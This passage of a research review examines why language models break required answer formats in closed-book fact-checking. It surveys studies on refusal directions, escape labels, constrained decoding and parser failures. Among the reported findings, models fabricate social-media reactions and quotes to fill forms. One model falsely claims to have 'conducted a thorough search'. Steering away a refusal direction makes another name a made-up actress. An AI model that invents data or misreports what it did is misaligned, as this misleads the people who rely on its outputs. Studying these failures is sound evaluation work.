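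A probe trained to separate safety refusals from answerable prompts was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. The component specific to knowledge refusals became prominent only in the final layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

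The analysis by Son and colleagues also suggests how a refusal might break a format. In the further-trained Llama model, the common direction in the final layer favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed words such as "yes" and "sure". The researchers took the activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. A reply that consists only of a JSON object must begin with a curly bracket. If the common direction made "sorry" more probable than the bracket, the reply would begin as prose and very likely continue that way. This is the most specific version of the hesitation explanation that the evidence allows, but it remains untested because the researchers did not ask for JSON.

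Their findings also may not carry over to CaseFacts. They kept only prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended, which favours clear cases, whereas a model may only half remember a Supreme Court decision. The amount of overlap also seems to depend on the prompts and the method. In Qwen3-4B, Itai and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.19 between the knowledge and safety directions that worked best for steering. However, they built the two directions from separate sets of questions and took them from different layers, and either choice could lower the figure.

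Itai and colleagues nevertheless found that changing one kind of refusal can affect the other. They asked Qwen3-4B who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. The model wrote in its reasoning that it did not recall such a character, and it did not name an actress. When the researchers subtracted the safety direction, the model confidently named a made-up actress.

They also found a direction for ambiguous questions, which matters here because the closed-book prompt in CaseFacts asks about "the case" without naming it. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the model at first gave a wrong answer, but when they added the ambiguity direction, it asked which bill the user meant. A request for the case's name in CaseFacts could arise in the same way. Subtracting this direction reduced abstention on questions about fictional entities but had almost no effect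 on safety refusals.

None of these experiments could have detected a format failure like those in CaseFacts. Ferrando and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in free text. Che and Li, like Itai and colleagues, had another language model label free-text replies. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a single digit but measured the probabilities of the permitted digits, so a tendency to reply in prose could have gone unnoticed. Gemma used the fifth option, abstaining, when it was available, which suggests that a model with low confidence can keep to the format if the format includes a way to abstain. The closed-book prompt in CaseFacts did not include one.

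## The view that the answer form has no place for "I don't know"

Suppose a model can't determine whether a claim is true, but the answer format accepts only "consistent" or "inconsistent". The model must either report a judgment it hasn't reached or express its uncertainty in a form the parser will reject. Putta and colleagues' closed-book prompt came close to this situation, since it had no label for uncertainty.

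The lack of an "I don't know" option explains why a doubtful model would leave the JSON object, which hesitation alone does not. It also fits the complete absence of format failures when the model has evidence, since a model that has found an answer doesn't need that option. The explanation is weaker because a doubtful model can always invent an answer in a readable format. Experiments have to settle whether it does that or breaks the format.

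### One unanswerable question in three forms

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) kept the question fixed and changed only the form of the answer. The inputs were 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies (12,400 and 870 in one case) but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting. The counts don't reveal that, so any definite description was an invention. Each model answered in three forms:

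- prose, in two to four sentences
- JSON with an escape value, which was "insufficient_evidence" in fields with a fixed list of entries and null in the others
- JSON without an escape value, which required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote

A program scored the JSON replies by checking whether the fields contained definite values. A language model judged the prose, and a second judge from another model family agreed with it 93% of the time. The table shows the share of replies that invented a reaction.

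| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON without escape value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused 40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
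| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 2B (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 declined to describe the reaction in 39 of 40 answers. When filling in the form, it used the escape value whenever one was available, but otherwise completed the form every time. In one case, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

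Haiku, by contrast, answered all 40 requests for the strict form in prose, explaining why it could not fill in the fields honestly. This is odd, because it invented reactions in more than half of its ordinary prose replies. The demand for a quote may have made the missing replies harder to overlook, but Usman did not test this.

Such replies are honest, but software that expects JSON can't distinguish them from a crash. Usman calls this problem the *refusal tax*. On the strict form, GPT-5.5 avoided it by returning false data. In the table, only GPT-5.5 with the escape value produced neither invented data nor broken formats.

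### The missing phone call

Usman repeated the test on 20 customer support tickets. Each ticket gave details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's words it had a note that the call had not been transcribed. The strict form asked for the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a verbatim quote.

Without the transcripts, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose on all 20 tickets, breaking the format each time. When Usman supplied the transcripts, both models filled in every field correctly on all 20, as did GPT-5.5 and Opus. The pattern is more extreme than in CaseFacts, and here the replies were certainly refusals. But no model could have learned in training what a customer said in an untranscribed call, so the tickets test how a model responds to a missing document, which may differ from how it responds to a fact it half remembers.

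Opus also declined, but it returned valid JSON in its own layout, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman calls this a *structured refusal*. A parser that accepts only the permitted entries would still reject it, but an evaluator could easily write a rule to recognise such replies and would not have to guess why the model broke the format.

How often Sonnet invented information depended heavily on the subject. It made up a crowd's mood in 90% of its replies to the strict form but never made up a customer's words. A model's behaviour on one kind of form is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle legal claims.

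### Why doubt goes into text fields

GPT-5.5 filled in the strict ticket form, but it did not treat the fields alike. It chose a sentiment from the fixed list on all 20 tickets, for instance "frustrated" for a high-priority customer who had called three times before. It invented complaints on three tickets. It never invented a quote, and instead wrote in that field that none was available. (Usman's abstract says that the model "quotes customers it never heard", which these counts contradict.)

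In a text field, a model can write that it has nothing to report, but in a closed list it can only choose one of the entries. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells models that can't find a required value to write "#" in a text field but to choose the first entry in a closed list. Anyone reading the data can spot a "#", but they can't tell a default entry from a real finding. If a fact-check used this rule with the labels "consistent" and "inconsistent", in that order, models would label every claim they couldn't judge as consistent.

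In CaseFacts, a model that behaved like GPT-5.5 would express its doubts in the explanation field and still choose a label, so its answer would be hedged but in the correct format.

An instruction not to guess can make some models invent fewer answers. Usman added one that forbade inferring sentiment and told the model to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the prose task, it cut inventions from 39% to 4%. On the strict form, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model, but Phi-4 went from inventing an answer every time to writing null in every field. Each model gave only ten replies in this test.

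When Phi-4 was told not to guess and had no permitted way to abstain, it wrote an entry that no parser would accept as a verdict. The model in CaseFacts must have done the same if this explanation is right. But that model was probably Gemma 3 27B, whose closest relatives filled in the form anyway.

Usman worked alone, and the groups are small, so a result of 0 in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. The posts came from templates, and Usman reached the GPT and Claude models through their makers' command-line programs, which may add hidden instructions. A more serious problem for this explanation is that the nine open models already invented reactions in 65% to 100% of their prose replies, so the form could not raise the rate much. Only GPT-5.5 switched almost completely from honest replies to invented ones. The next largest rise was in Gemma 4 e4B, from 65% to 100%.

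### What happens when the form offers a way out

If models break the format because it has no label for "I don't know", adding one should turn unreadable replies into readable abstentions. Bakke and Heggelund (2025) included such a label in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, a study in which they asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge 500 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset closed-book, as supported, refuted, conflicting or "Not Enough Evidence". They prompted the model to write three questions about each claim, answer them from its own knowledge and then give a verdict.

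| Verdict | From internal knowledge | With retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 99 | 142 |
| Refuted | 133 | 334 |
| Not Enough Evidence | 235 | 12 |
| Conflicting evidence | 33 | 12 |

Without evidence, the model abstained on 47% of the claims, against 2.4% when a full fact-checking system built on the same model supplied retrieved evidence. Both columns add up to 500, so Bakke and Heggelund recorded no unreadable replies. The models and claims differ too much from those in CaseFacts to conclude that the 47% reflects the same doubt as the 38% there, now expressed through a permitted answer. Abstention rates also vary widely between models. Bakke and Heggelund cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT 3.5 withheld a verdict on only 1% to 8% of claims.

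A model's stated reason for choosing the label isn't always reliable. When asked whether Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial, Llama wrote that it had found no credible sources "after conducting a thorough search", although it had no means of searching.

Models sometimes break the answer format even when the labels include a way to abstain. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, added "Not Enough Information" to the labels for 15 models and still collected 1,035 malformed replies. They checked 109 of these by hand and could recover the intended label from every one, so the failures in that sample were not refusals.

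Offering a "NotEnoughInfo" label also doesn't make closed-book verdicts accurate. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, label 1,738 Japanese claims as supported, refuted or "NotEnoughInfo". The models' macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight, was between 0.44 and 0.60 when they judged the claim alone and between 0.69 and 0.77 when they also had the deciding passage. Part of the gap may come from the scoring because, as in FEVER, the annotators' "NotEnoughInfo" label describes their sources, not the model's knowledge.

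### Taking the label away

In *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of removing an "unclear" label. They first asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate news statements as "true", "false" or "unclear". Depending on the version, the models did not choose true or false for 28 to 66 of the 300 statements from before their training data ended. The researchers then repeated the test with only "true" and "false" as options.

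These models mostly guessed, giving a majority verdict of true or false on 99.4% of statements. The researchers recorded only 39 results as "NA". If a missing label reliably broke the format, many replies would have been unreadable. However, the 99.4% could include some refusals, because the program that cleaned up the replies matched any unrecognised text to the most similar permitted label.

Forced verdicts were less reliable than unforced ones. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had an F1 score of 78% on statements it had previously labelled "unclear", against 91% on statements it had judged without being forced. For the March version of GPT-3.5, the scores were 59% and 90%. These gaps are evidence that the models had used "unclear" for claims they would have judged unreliably. They are weaker evidence for Mirza and colleagues' conclusion that forcing a choice makes models less factual, because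 the two scores come from different statements, and the forced verdicts were on statements that were difficult for the models.

### A label can also create abstention

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, took a less favourable view of such labels. They gave three models 1,000 logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. When the researchers removed the option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on.

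Chance would give 50%, so the models did only somewhat better than guessing. If a model solved some of these problems and guessed the rest, a score of 66% would mean it had solved about a third of them (0.32 + 0.68 ÷ 2 = 0.66). On that estimate, most of the abstentions were justified, but a substantial minority were not.

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean", and the models chose these almost as often. They conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention. But one reply they print suggests that the model used the extra option to express doubt, much as the missing-label explanation predicts. The model wrote that it could not determine the truth value and would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

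The effect was small on four-option exam questions, where the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time. A closed-book fact-check has two possible answers, like the logic problems, but it is about facts, like many exam questions, so it's unclear which result applies.

The wording of the option can also affect how often a model abstains. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models on questions about images taken in fog. In dense fog, Qwen-2B abstained on 85% of questions when the option said that the image was too unclear, and on 53% when it said "I don't know". Two other models showed no such difference.

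Some models almost never use an escape option. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions and told eleven models that they could answer "none". The models still picked a wrong answer on between 12% and 97.5% of the questions. An evaluator who adds an escape option therefore has to measure whether the model uses it.

### How constrained decoding works

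Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break the format by repeating the same steps until the reply is complete:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. The software works out which tokens could continue a permitted reply and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
3. It divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they again add up to 1.
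4. It picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the reply.

The third step is a simple division:

new probability = old probability ÷ Z

Here Z is the total probability that the model had given to the permitted tokens. Suppose each label is one token, and at the verdict field the model gives "uncertain" a probability of 0.80, "consistent" 0.15 and "inconsistent" 0.05. If the form permits only the last two, Z is 0.20, and dividing by Z gives new probabilities of 0.75 for "consistent" and 0.25 for "inconsistent". The reply will probably be "consistent", and readers can't tell from it that the model had given "uncertain" a probability of 0.80. If the form also permits "uncertain", Z is 1 and the probabilities stay the same.

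Permitting an entry such as "I don't know" helps only if the model uses it. Usman ran the social media test under constrained decoding with five open models. Even with such an entry available, all five invented a reaction every time and never used the entry for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Two of them used it 12 times in total in a field for how controversial the post was. Usman argues that the models detected the option but didn't use it where that would have meant leaving out an answer. A simpler explanation is that they hadn't detected that the replies to the post were missing, since all five also invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers.

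### Choosing a tool or none

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured how constrained decoding affects abstention when the answer form always allows it. The models had to choose a tool, which is an outside program, such as a weather service, that a model can call. Each prompt contained a user's request, ten tools, and an instruction to answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Lee tested three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean on 200 requests, each in one version with a suitable tool and one without.

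Constrained decoding restricts which tokens the model can produce and also determines where the reply ends. Lee separated these two effects by running identical prompts under three conditions. In the first, the model wrote freely for up to 256 tokens. In the second, the software stopped it at the end of the first line. In the third, the software also restricted that line to the ten tool names and "None". The table gives the accuracy on requests for which "None" was the correct answer.

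| Model and language | Free | One line | One line, restricted | Change from free to restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | −29.5 points |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | −8.8 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | +1.5 |

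Accuracy fell clearly in four of the six cases, even though "None" was always available. On requests that did need a tool, constrained decoding raised accuracy in every case. So the models were more likely to name a tool under constrained decoding than when writing freely, whether or not a tool was suitable.

The smallest model's Korean results show why the middle condition matters. Cutting the reply to one line lowered the result by 20 points, and adding the restriction raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the first and third conditions would have shown a difference of 0.5 points and missed both changes.

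Lee then looked at 698 replies that the restriction had changed from wrong to a correct "None". Without the restriction, 545 of them had contained no readable answer. The scoring rule had not rejected a correct decision in any of them. Lee concludes that the restriction repairs unreadable output but does not improve the model's judgment.

These 545 replies show that unreadable output can become a correct abstention when the software forces a choice. But Lee selected only replies that ended in "None", and other unreadable replies may have turned into tool names, so we can't use this sample to estimate how often unreadable output hides an abstention.

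The models are also far smaller than those most fact-checkers use. Lee gave them plain text to continue, not the chat format their makers trained them to use, and reports that they produced far fewer unreadable replies in the chat format.

### When restriction helps

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that restricting the answer generally raised accuracy when the prompt and output format stayed the same. They argue that the losses in earlier comparisons came from using different prompts and formats, not from the restriction. In one test, models had to join the last letters of four names, and the software permitted only answers of exactly four letters. With the same reasoning text, this restriction raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%.

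They also give a proof that the restriction can't do harm under certain conditions. The chance of writing the correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Constrained decoding divides each of those probabilities by its own Z:

chance with restriction = chance without restriction ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Z is never greater than 1, so the chance can only stay the same or rise. The proof holds only if the correct answer is among the permitted ones, because otherwise the software sets its probability to zero.

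Lee's results seem to contradict the proof, because accuracy fell even though "None" was permitted. This is probably because the proof treats the correct answer as one exact sequence of tokens, whereas Lee's scoring accepted any reply that contained "None" before the name of any tool. A model writing freely could therefore explain briefly before writing "None". The restriction ruled out those replies, so the model had to choose its answer at the first token.

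Nguyen and colleagues tested mathematics and letter puzzles, which always have an answer, so abstaining was never correct. The proof therefore does not cover a model that would abstain in a closed-book check with only two labels.

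## The view that these are ordinary output faults

Unlike the first two explanations, the third does not assume that the model is uncertain. Language models break requested formats on many kinds of task, and how often they do so depends on the model, the format and the program that reads the reply. On this view, the 4,016 failures in CaseFacts are ordinary faults, such as text outside the JSON object, a missing bracket or a label not listed in the prompt.

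The default alternative explanation is that these are ordinary output faults. Unreadable replies are common enough that an evaluator should suspect the prompt and the parser first, and look for a deeper cause only if those can't account for the numbers. No published work appears to argue this about the CaseFacts result, and Putta and colleagues suggest only hesitation as a cause, so support for this view comes from studies of other tasks.

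### Two models with the same evidence

The closest comparison comes from *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, which tested two open models of about the same size, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models judged claims from FEVER, FEVEROUS and SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, using up to 256 or 2,048 tokens of evidence retrieved from Wikipedia or research abstracts. They had to choose between supported, refuted and not enough information. Half of the prompts asked for a one-letter code (A, B or C) and half for the exact label. The researchers counted any other reply as invalid and limited replies to 16 tokens.

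The table shows how often the models gave invalid answers.

| Dataset | Llama, codes | Llama, labels | Qwen, codes | Qwen, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 6.52% | 8.25% | 0.02% | 0% |
| FEVEROUS | 13.97% | 8.16% | 0.10% | 0% |
| SciFact | 2.36% | 14.89% | 0.19% | 0% |

These are percentages of observations, which are small groups of replies about one claim. An observation contains two replies for FEVER and FEVEROUS and six for SciFact, and it counts as invalid if any of its replies is invalid. The rates for single replies are therefore lower. Llama broke the format in 5.3% of its 235,200 replies, and Qwen broke it in 43 of its 235,200.

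Both models had evidence and were allowed to abstain, so these failures can't come from the lack of either. Some doubt was surely present, because a search often misses the passage that settles a claim, but doubt doesn't explain the gap between the models well. Llama produced almost 300 times as many invalid replies as Qwen, although the two were about equally accurate on FEVEROUS.

The requested format also affected how often Llama's replies were invalid. Asking for labels instead of codes raised the invalid share of its single replies from 0.6% to 3.9% on SciFact but lowered it from 9.3% to 5.0% on FEVEROUS. The claims and evidence were the same for both formats, so Llama's knowledge can't explain these changes. The results also don't show that either format is generally safer.

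### What made the replies invalid

The 16-token limit cut off 94% of Llama's invalid replies. A code or label takes only a few tokens, so a reply that reached the limit had almost certainly broken the format rule already. Many of these replies contained unrequested explanations.

The researchers then reparsed every reply with their more lenient parser, which recovered usable verdicts from 48% of the 12,420 Llama replies that the strict parser had rejected as invalid. In 596 of these replies, the answer differed from a permitted one only in details such as capital letters or punctuation. In another 5,391, a clear answer was followed by an explanation.

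The lenient parser recovered 69% of the invalid replies to prompts that asked for labels, but only 30% of those to prompts that asked for codes. The published counts give no breakdown by cause for the 6,433 replies it could not recover. Some may be abstentions, and others may be explanations that the limit cut off before Llama reached its verdict.

A strict parser could also have discarded clear verdicts in CaseFacts. But including an explanation would not by itself have broken the format, because the prompt asked for one inside the JSON object.

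### Failure rates on other tasks

A rate of 38% could come from ordinary faults, because some models break the format more often than that even on tasks that have a definite answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open models on 15 sets of questions. They told the models to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and a program searched for that pattern. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, Llama-3 70B broke the format more than 60% of the time and Qwen-3 32B about 20%. Medium-sized and large models often had almost no failures on multiple-choice questions or on questions about a supplied passage.

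Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report that larger models tend to make fewer formatting errors, but with large exceptions. In mathematics, unreadable replies lowered the measured accuracy of Llama-3 70B by 29 percentage points and that of the smaller Llama-3 8B by less than one point. They suggest that such differences may come from a model's size, the examples used to teach it to follow instructions, or later training meant to make it behave as its developers want. None of these causes involves the model's doubt about a particular question.

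In a test closer to closed-book checking, *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to list 10, 20 or 30 academic papers in a given field of computer science, with each paper's author, title, venue, year and type in strict JSON. Some runs allowed online search, so the models did not always rely on memory alone. Of 22,800 replies, 90.58% were well-formed JSON. The researchers also checked whether the papers existed, so bad formatting can be compared with missing knowledge. These are seven of the models.

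| Model | Replies in well-formed JSON | Citations judged fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 22% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 98% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 51% |
| Kimi K2 | 89% | 42% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 63% | 95% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 49% | 79% |

Hunyuan and UI-TARS account for about 70% of the failures. Across all 13 models, those that fabricated more citations tended to break the format more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). This could mean that ignorance disrupts the format, but weaker models may be worse at both recalling papers and writing JSON. Grok is a clear exception, since it invented four out of five citations but nearly always put them in the requested form.

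Models also make up labels. For *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, Kasliwal and Singh (2026) trained three models at the online marketplace eBay to sort messages between buyers and sellers into 112 topics. The models sometimes returned topics that were not on the list, most often plausible combinations of words from real topics, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue". This happened in 0.11% of 39,172 test messages for the smallest model and 0.26% for the largest. The invented labels do not indicate uncertainty. The live system replaces common ones with the closest permitted topic or drops them.

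The rates at eBay are more than a hundred times lower than the failure rate in CaseFacts. They probably understate how often models invent labels in general, because Kasliwal and Singh trained their models on the permitted topics, while the CaseFacts model got its two labels only from the prompt.

### One model with two very different rates

This explains why models differ from one another. In CaseFacts, however, the same model very probably produced both sets of replies, and its failure rate rose from zero with evidence to 38% without it. An ordinary fault can explain that rise only if something in the closed-book prompt made the fault far more likely.

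The model's record on other tasks makes this harder to believe. It was probably Gemma 3 27B, which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tested. Unreadable replies lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, by nothing measurable on questions about a passage and by 1.1 points in mathematics. The multiple-choice tests covered school and university subjects and supplied no evidence, so answering from memory does not generally make this model break a format. These figures leave out unreadable replies that would have been wrong anyway, and the tests asked for a final line of text, which is easier to write correctly than a JSON object. Even so, nothing in the figures suggests that the model would break the format on two questions in five.

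### Could longer replies explain the jump?

Perhaps harder questions lead to longer replies, which contain more faults. A model without a case summary might discuss several decisions it has only partly memorized, and each extra sentence is another chance to misplace a quotation mark or omit the closing bracket. The format could then break without any intent to abstain.

A rough calculation shows how much longer the replies would have to be. Suppose every token has the same small chance, p, of breaking the format. Then for replies of n tokens:

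share of readable replies = (1 − p)ⁿ

There were no failures in about 10,470 grounded replies, so the true failure rate was probably below 0.03%. For closed-book replies to fail 38% of the time with the same per-token error rate p, they would have to be about 1,700 times as long as the grounded ones. If a grounded reply had 100 tokens, a closed-book reply would need 170,000. Small slips accumulating at a constant rate therefore can't explain the result.

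If replies had a length limit, a modest increase in length could make many of them unreadable at once, because every reply that passed the limit would lose its closing bracket. For this to explain the failures, the model would still have to write much more without the case summary than with it. It's not obvious that it would, since it had no evidence to discuss.

Comparisons between models also give little support to the idea that longer replies cause faults. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models on whether an answer to a reasoning question was correct. A program could read 94.2% of them. The failures were concentrated in the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, which gave unreadable output 23% of the time. Its replies were also the shortest, averaging 131 characters, while the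 other models averaged between 738 and 3,324. A weak model can evidently break the format even in a short reply. Length may still have an effect within a single model, which Zhang and Martinez did not measure.

### Taking information away

Zhang and Martinez also varied the prompt. Their basic prompt included a reference answer. A second prompt also asked the model to rate the difficulty of the task from 1 to 5. A third left out the reference answer, so the model had to solve the problem itself. Each model judged 250 answers ten times with each prompt. For each combination of model and prompt, the researchers excluded any answer with fewer than three readable judgments.

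When the prompt asked for the extra rating, the researchers dropped 119 of the 250 answers for Gemma 3 1B. For every other combination of model and prompt, they dropped at most 13 answers from either of the two sets. Leaving out the reference answer made the models much less accurate, and on the harder set all seven accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. But they still mostly gave readable verdicts. Even if every unreadable reply in the study had come from the prompt without a reference answer, about 17% of the replies to that prompt would have been unreadable.

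This supports the view that the layout of the reply matters more than missing information. But it doesn't explain the CaseFacts result, because that closed-book prompt asked for no additional output. The comparison is also imperfect, since a model can try to work out the answer to a reasoning question but can't work out what a court decided.

A small test in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* gives this view less support. The researchers took 64 claims from each dataset and removed the evidence, but still told the models to judge by it. Qwen answered "not enough information" every time. Llama gave either that answer or an invalid one in all but one case.

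Llama's rate of invalid replies is not reported, but the accuracy figures for FEVER allow an estimate. Qwen always answered "not enough information" and was right 39.1% of the time, so that label was correct for 39.1% of the claims. Llama was right only 24.2% of the time, which means that on the claims where that label was correct, it gave the label about 62% of the time and an invalid reply about 38% of the time. (The match with the CaseFacts figure is a coincidence.) When Llama had evidence, 3.5% of its FEVER replies were invalid under the same sampling settings. A similar estimate for SciFact gives a smaller rise, from 1.8% with evidence to about 6% without it.

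The FEVER estimate is based on only 25 claims, and the rate with evidence covers all kinds of claim. Still, it suggests that removing the evidence can make one model break the format about ten times as often, even when the format includes a way to abstain. Qwen kept to the format throughout, so whether missing evidence leads to unreadable output seems to depend on the model, as the ordinary-fault view partly predicts. But Gemma 3 27B has been about as reliable on other tasks as Qwen was here, so its 38% remains surprising.

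If ordinary faults do explain the CaseFacts results, the most plausible kind is one that the closed-book prompt's wording triggers repeatedly. That prompt uses the word "inconsistent" only in its output template, so a model that is not allowed to answer "consistent" might write "not consistent" instead, much as the eBay models came up with "shipping-issue". A strict parser would reject this label every time. The lenient parser that recovered Llama's verdicts would also reject it, because that parser does not accept negated labels. This fault would still depend partly on doubt, because the model's doubt about a claim rules out "consistent" and so could determine which claims received the unreadable label.

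## Where the explanations part, and the experiments that bear on them

All three explanations fit the totals in CaseFacts, but they lead to different predictions. If lack of knowledge stops a model from giving a verdict, removing the evidence should produce non-answers even when the rest of the prompt stays the same. If the cause is an answer format with no option for doubt, adding an "unsure" label should turn most of those non-answers into "unsure" answers. If the failures are ordinary faults, they should depend much more on the model and the prompt's wording than on the claim.

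Several studies have given models the same questions with and without evidence. Most measured accuracy or abstention and did not count unreadable replies, so they offer only indirect evidence about CaseFacts.

### Removing the evidence

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make the comparison that changes the least in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with either the claim alone, the claim and passages from a simple word-matching search, or the claim and gold evidence. They used 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck, a set of social media claims about the climate. The table shows the model's accuracy.

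| Evidence | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved passages | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, Opus judged 51 claims correctly without evidence and 55 with gold evidence. On ClimateCheck, the difference was a single claim.

Usmanova and colleagues report no format failures for Opus and do not say how often it chose the label for insufficient evidence. If they scored unreadable replies as wrong, Opus's accuracy means that at most 12 of its 63 closed-book replies on AVeriTeC (19%) were unreadable. A failure rate of 38% would have capped its accuracy at 62%, so removing the evidence did not affect Opus as it did the model in CaseFacts. But Opus is a much stronger model, and it may have seen many of the verdicts in training because AVeriTeC takes its claims from fact-checking websites.

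Older models were often less likely to answer without evidence. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared how often three leading models of the time abstained with and without retrieved text.

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Gemini's 100% rate comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers can change over time. A model without access to current information has good reason to decline such questions, however much it learned in training. A Supreme Court decision doesn't change in this way, although a later decision may overrule it.

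Joren and colleagues used a language model to grade free-text answers and did not report format failures separately. Their grading could have hidden some of these failures, because it put empty answers in the same category as "I don't know". A program extracted each final answer by looking for the words "The answer is:", so a reply without these words might have counted as an abstention.

They also tested a small model, Mistral 7B, with prompts that told it to write "I don't know" if it was uncertain. On Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, it abstained on 29.8% of questions without retrieval and 11.8% with it. On HotPotQA, it abstained on 7.6% without retrieval and 9.2% with it, a difference of eight questions out of 500 that could easily be chance.

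In *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) tested six models on four sets of questions. Every prompt told the model to answer "Unanswerable" when it was not sure. To remove the evidence, they deleted the passage and the words "using following documents", so the prompts with and without evidence were almost the same. The table shows the share of answerable questions on which each model switched from answering to abstaining.

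| Model | SQuAD2 (general facts) | PubmedQA (yes/no) | BioASQ (yes/no) | QASPER (computer science papers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 91.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.8% | 59.3% | 36.4% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.5% | 62.0% | 45.7% | 38.2% |
| Vicuna | 33.6% | 29.0% | 10.7% | 44.9% |
| Llama 2 | 29.8% | 16.6% | 2.8% | 20.6% |
| Mistral | 12.6% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 64.5% |

Removing the passage made every model abstain on some questions it had answered before, but the share of questions varied widely. Flan-T5, an open Google model, had both the highest and the lowest share. It stopped answering nine in ten of the general questions and none of the biomedical yes/no questions.

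Unreadable replies don't appear in these results either. For yes/no questions, a program matched the first words of each reply to "yes", "no" or "unanswerable", but Wen and colleagues do not report how many replies matched none of them.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) used constrained decoding to rule out format failures. Three small models had to reply in JSON with a field that could contain only "answer" or "abstain". When Phi-4-mini was given gold passages and told to abstain if they were insufficient, it abstained on 43.8% of the questions from Natural Questions and 37.0% of those from HotpotQA. With no passages, it abstained on 66.8% and 95.0%. Some of the increase may come from the wording, since the first prompt told the model to use only the passages and the second told it to answer from its own knowledge.

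Many models that are allowed to abstain therefore give non-answers when the evidence is removed. None of these studies shows that removing evidence produces unreadable replies. The closest result is still the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B on 64 FEVER claims, where invalid replies seem to have become about ten times as common without evidence.

### Evidence that doesn't settle the question

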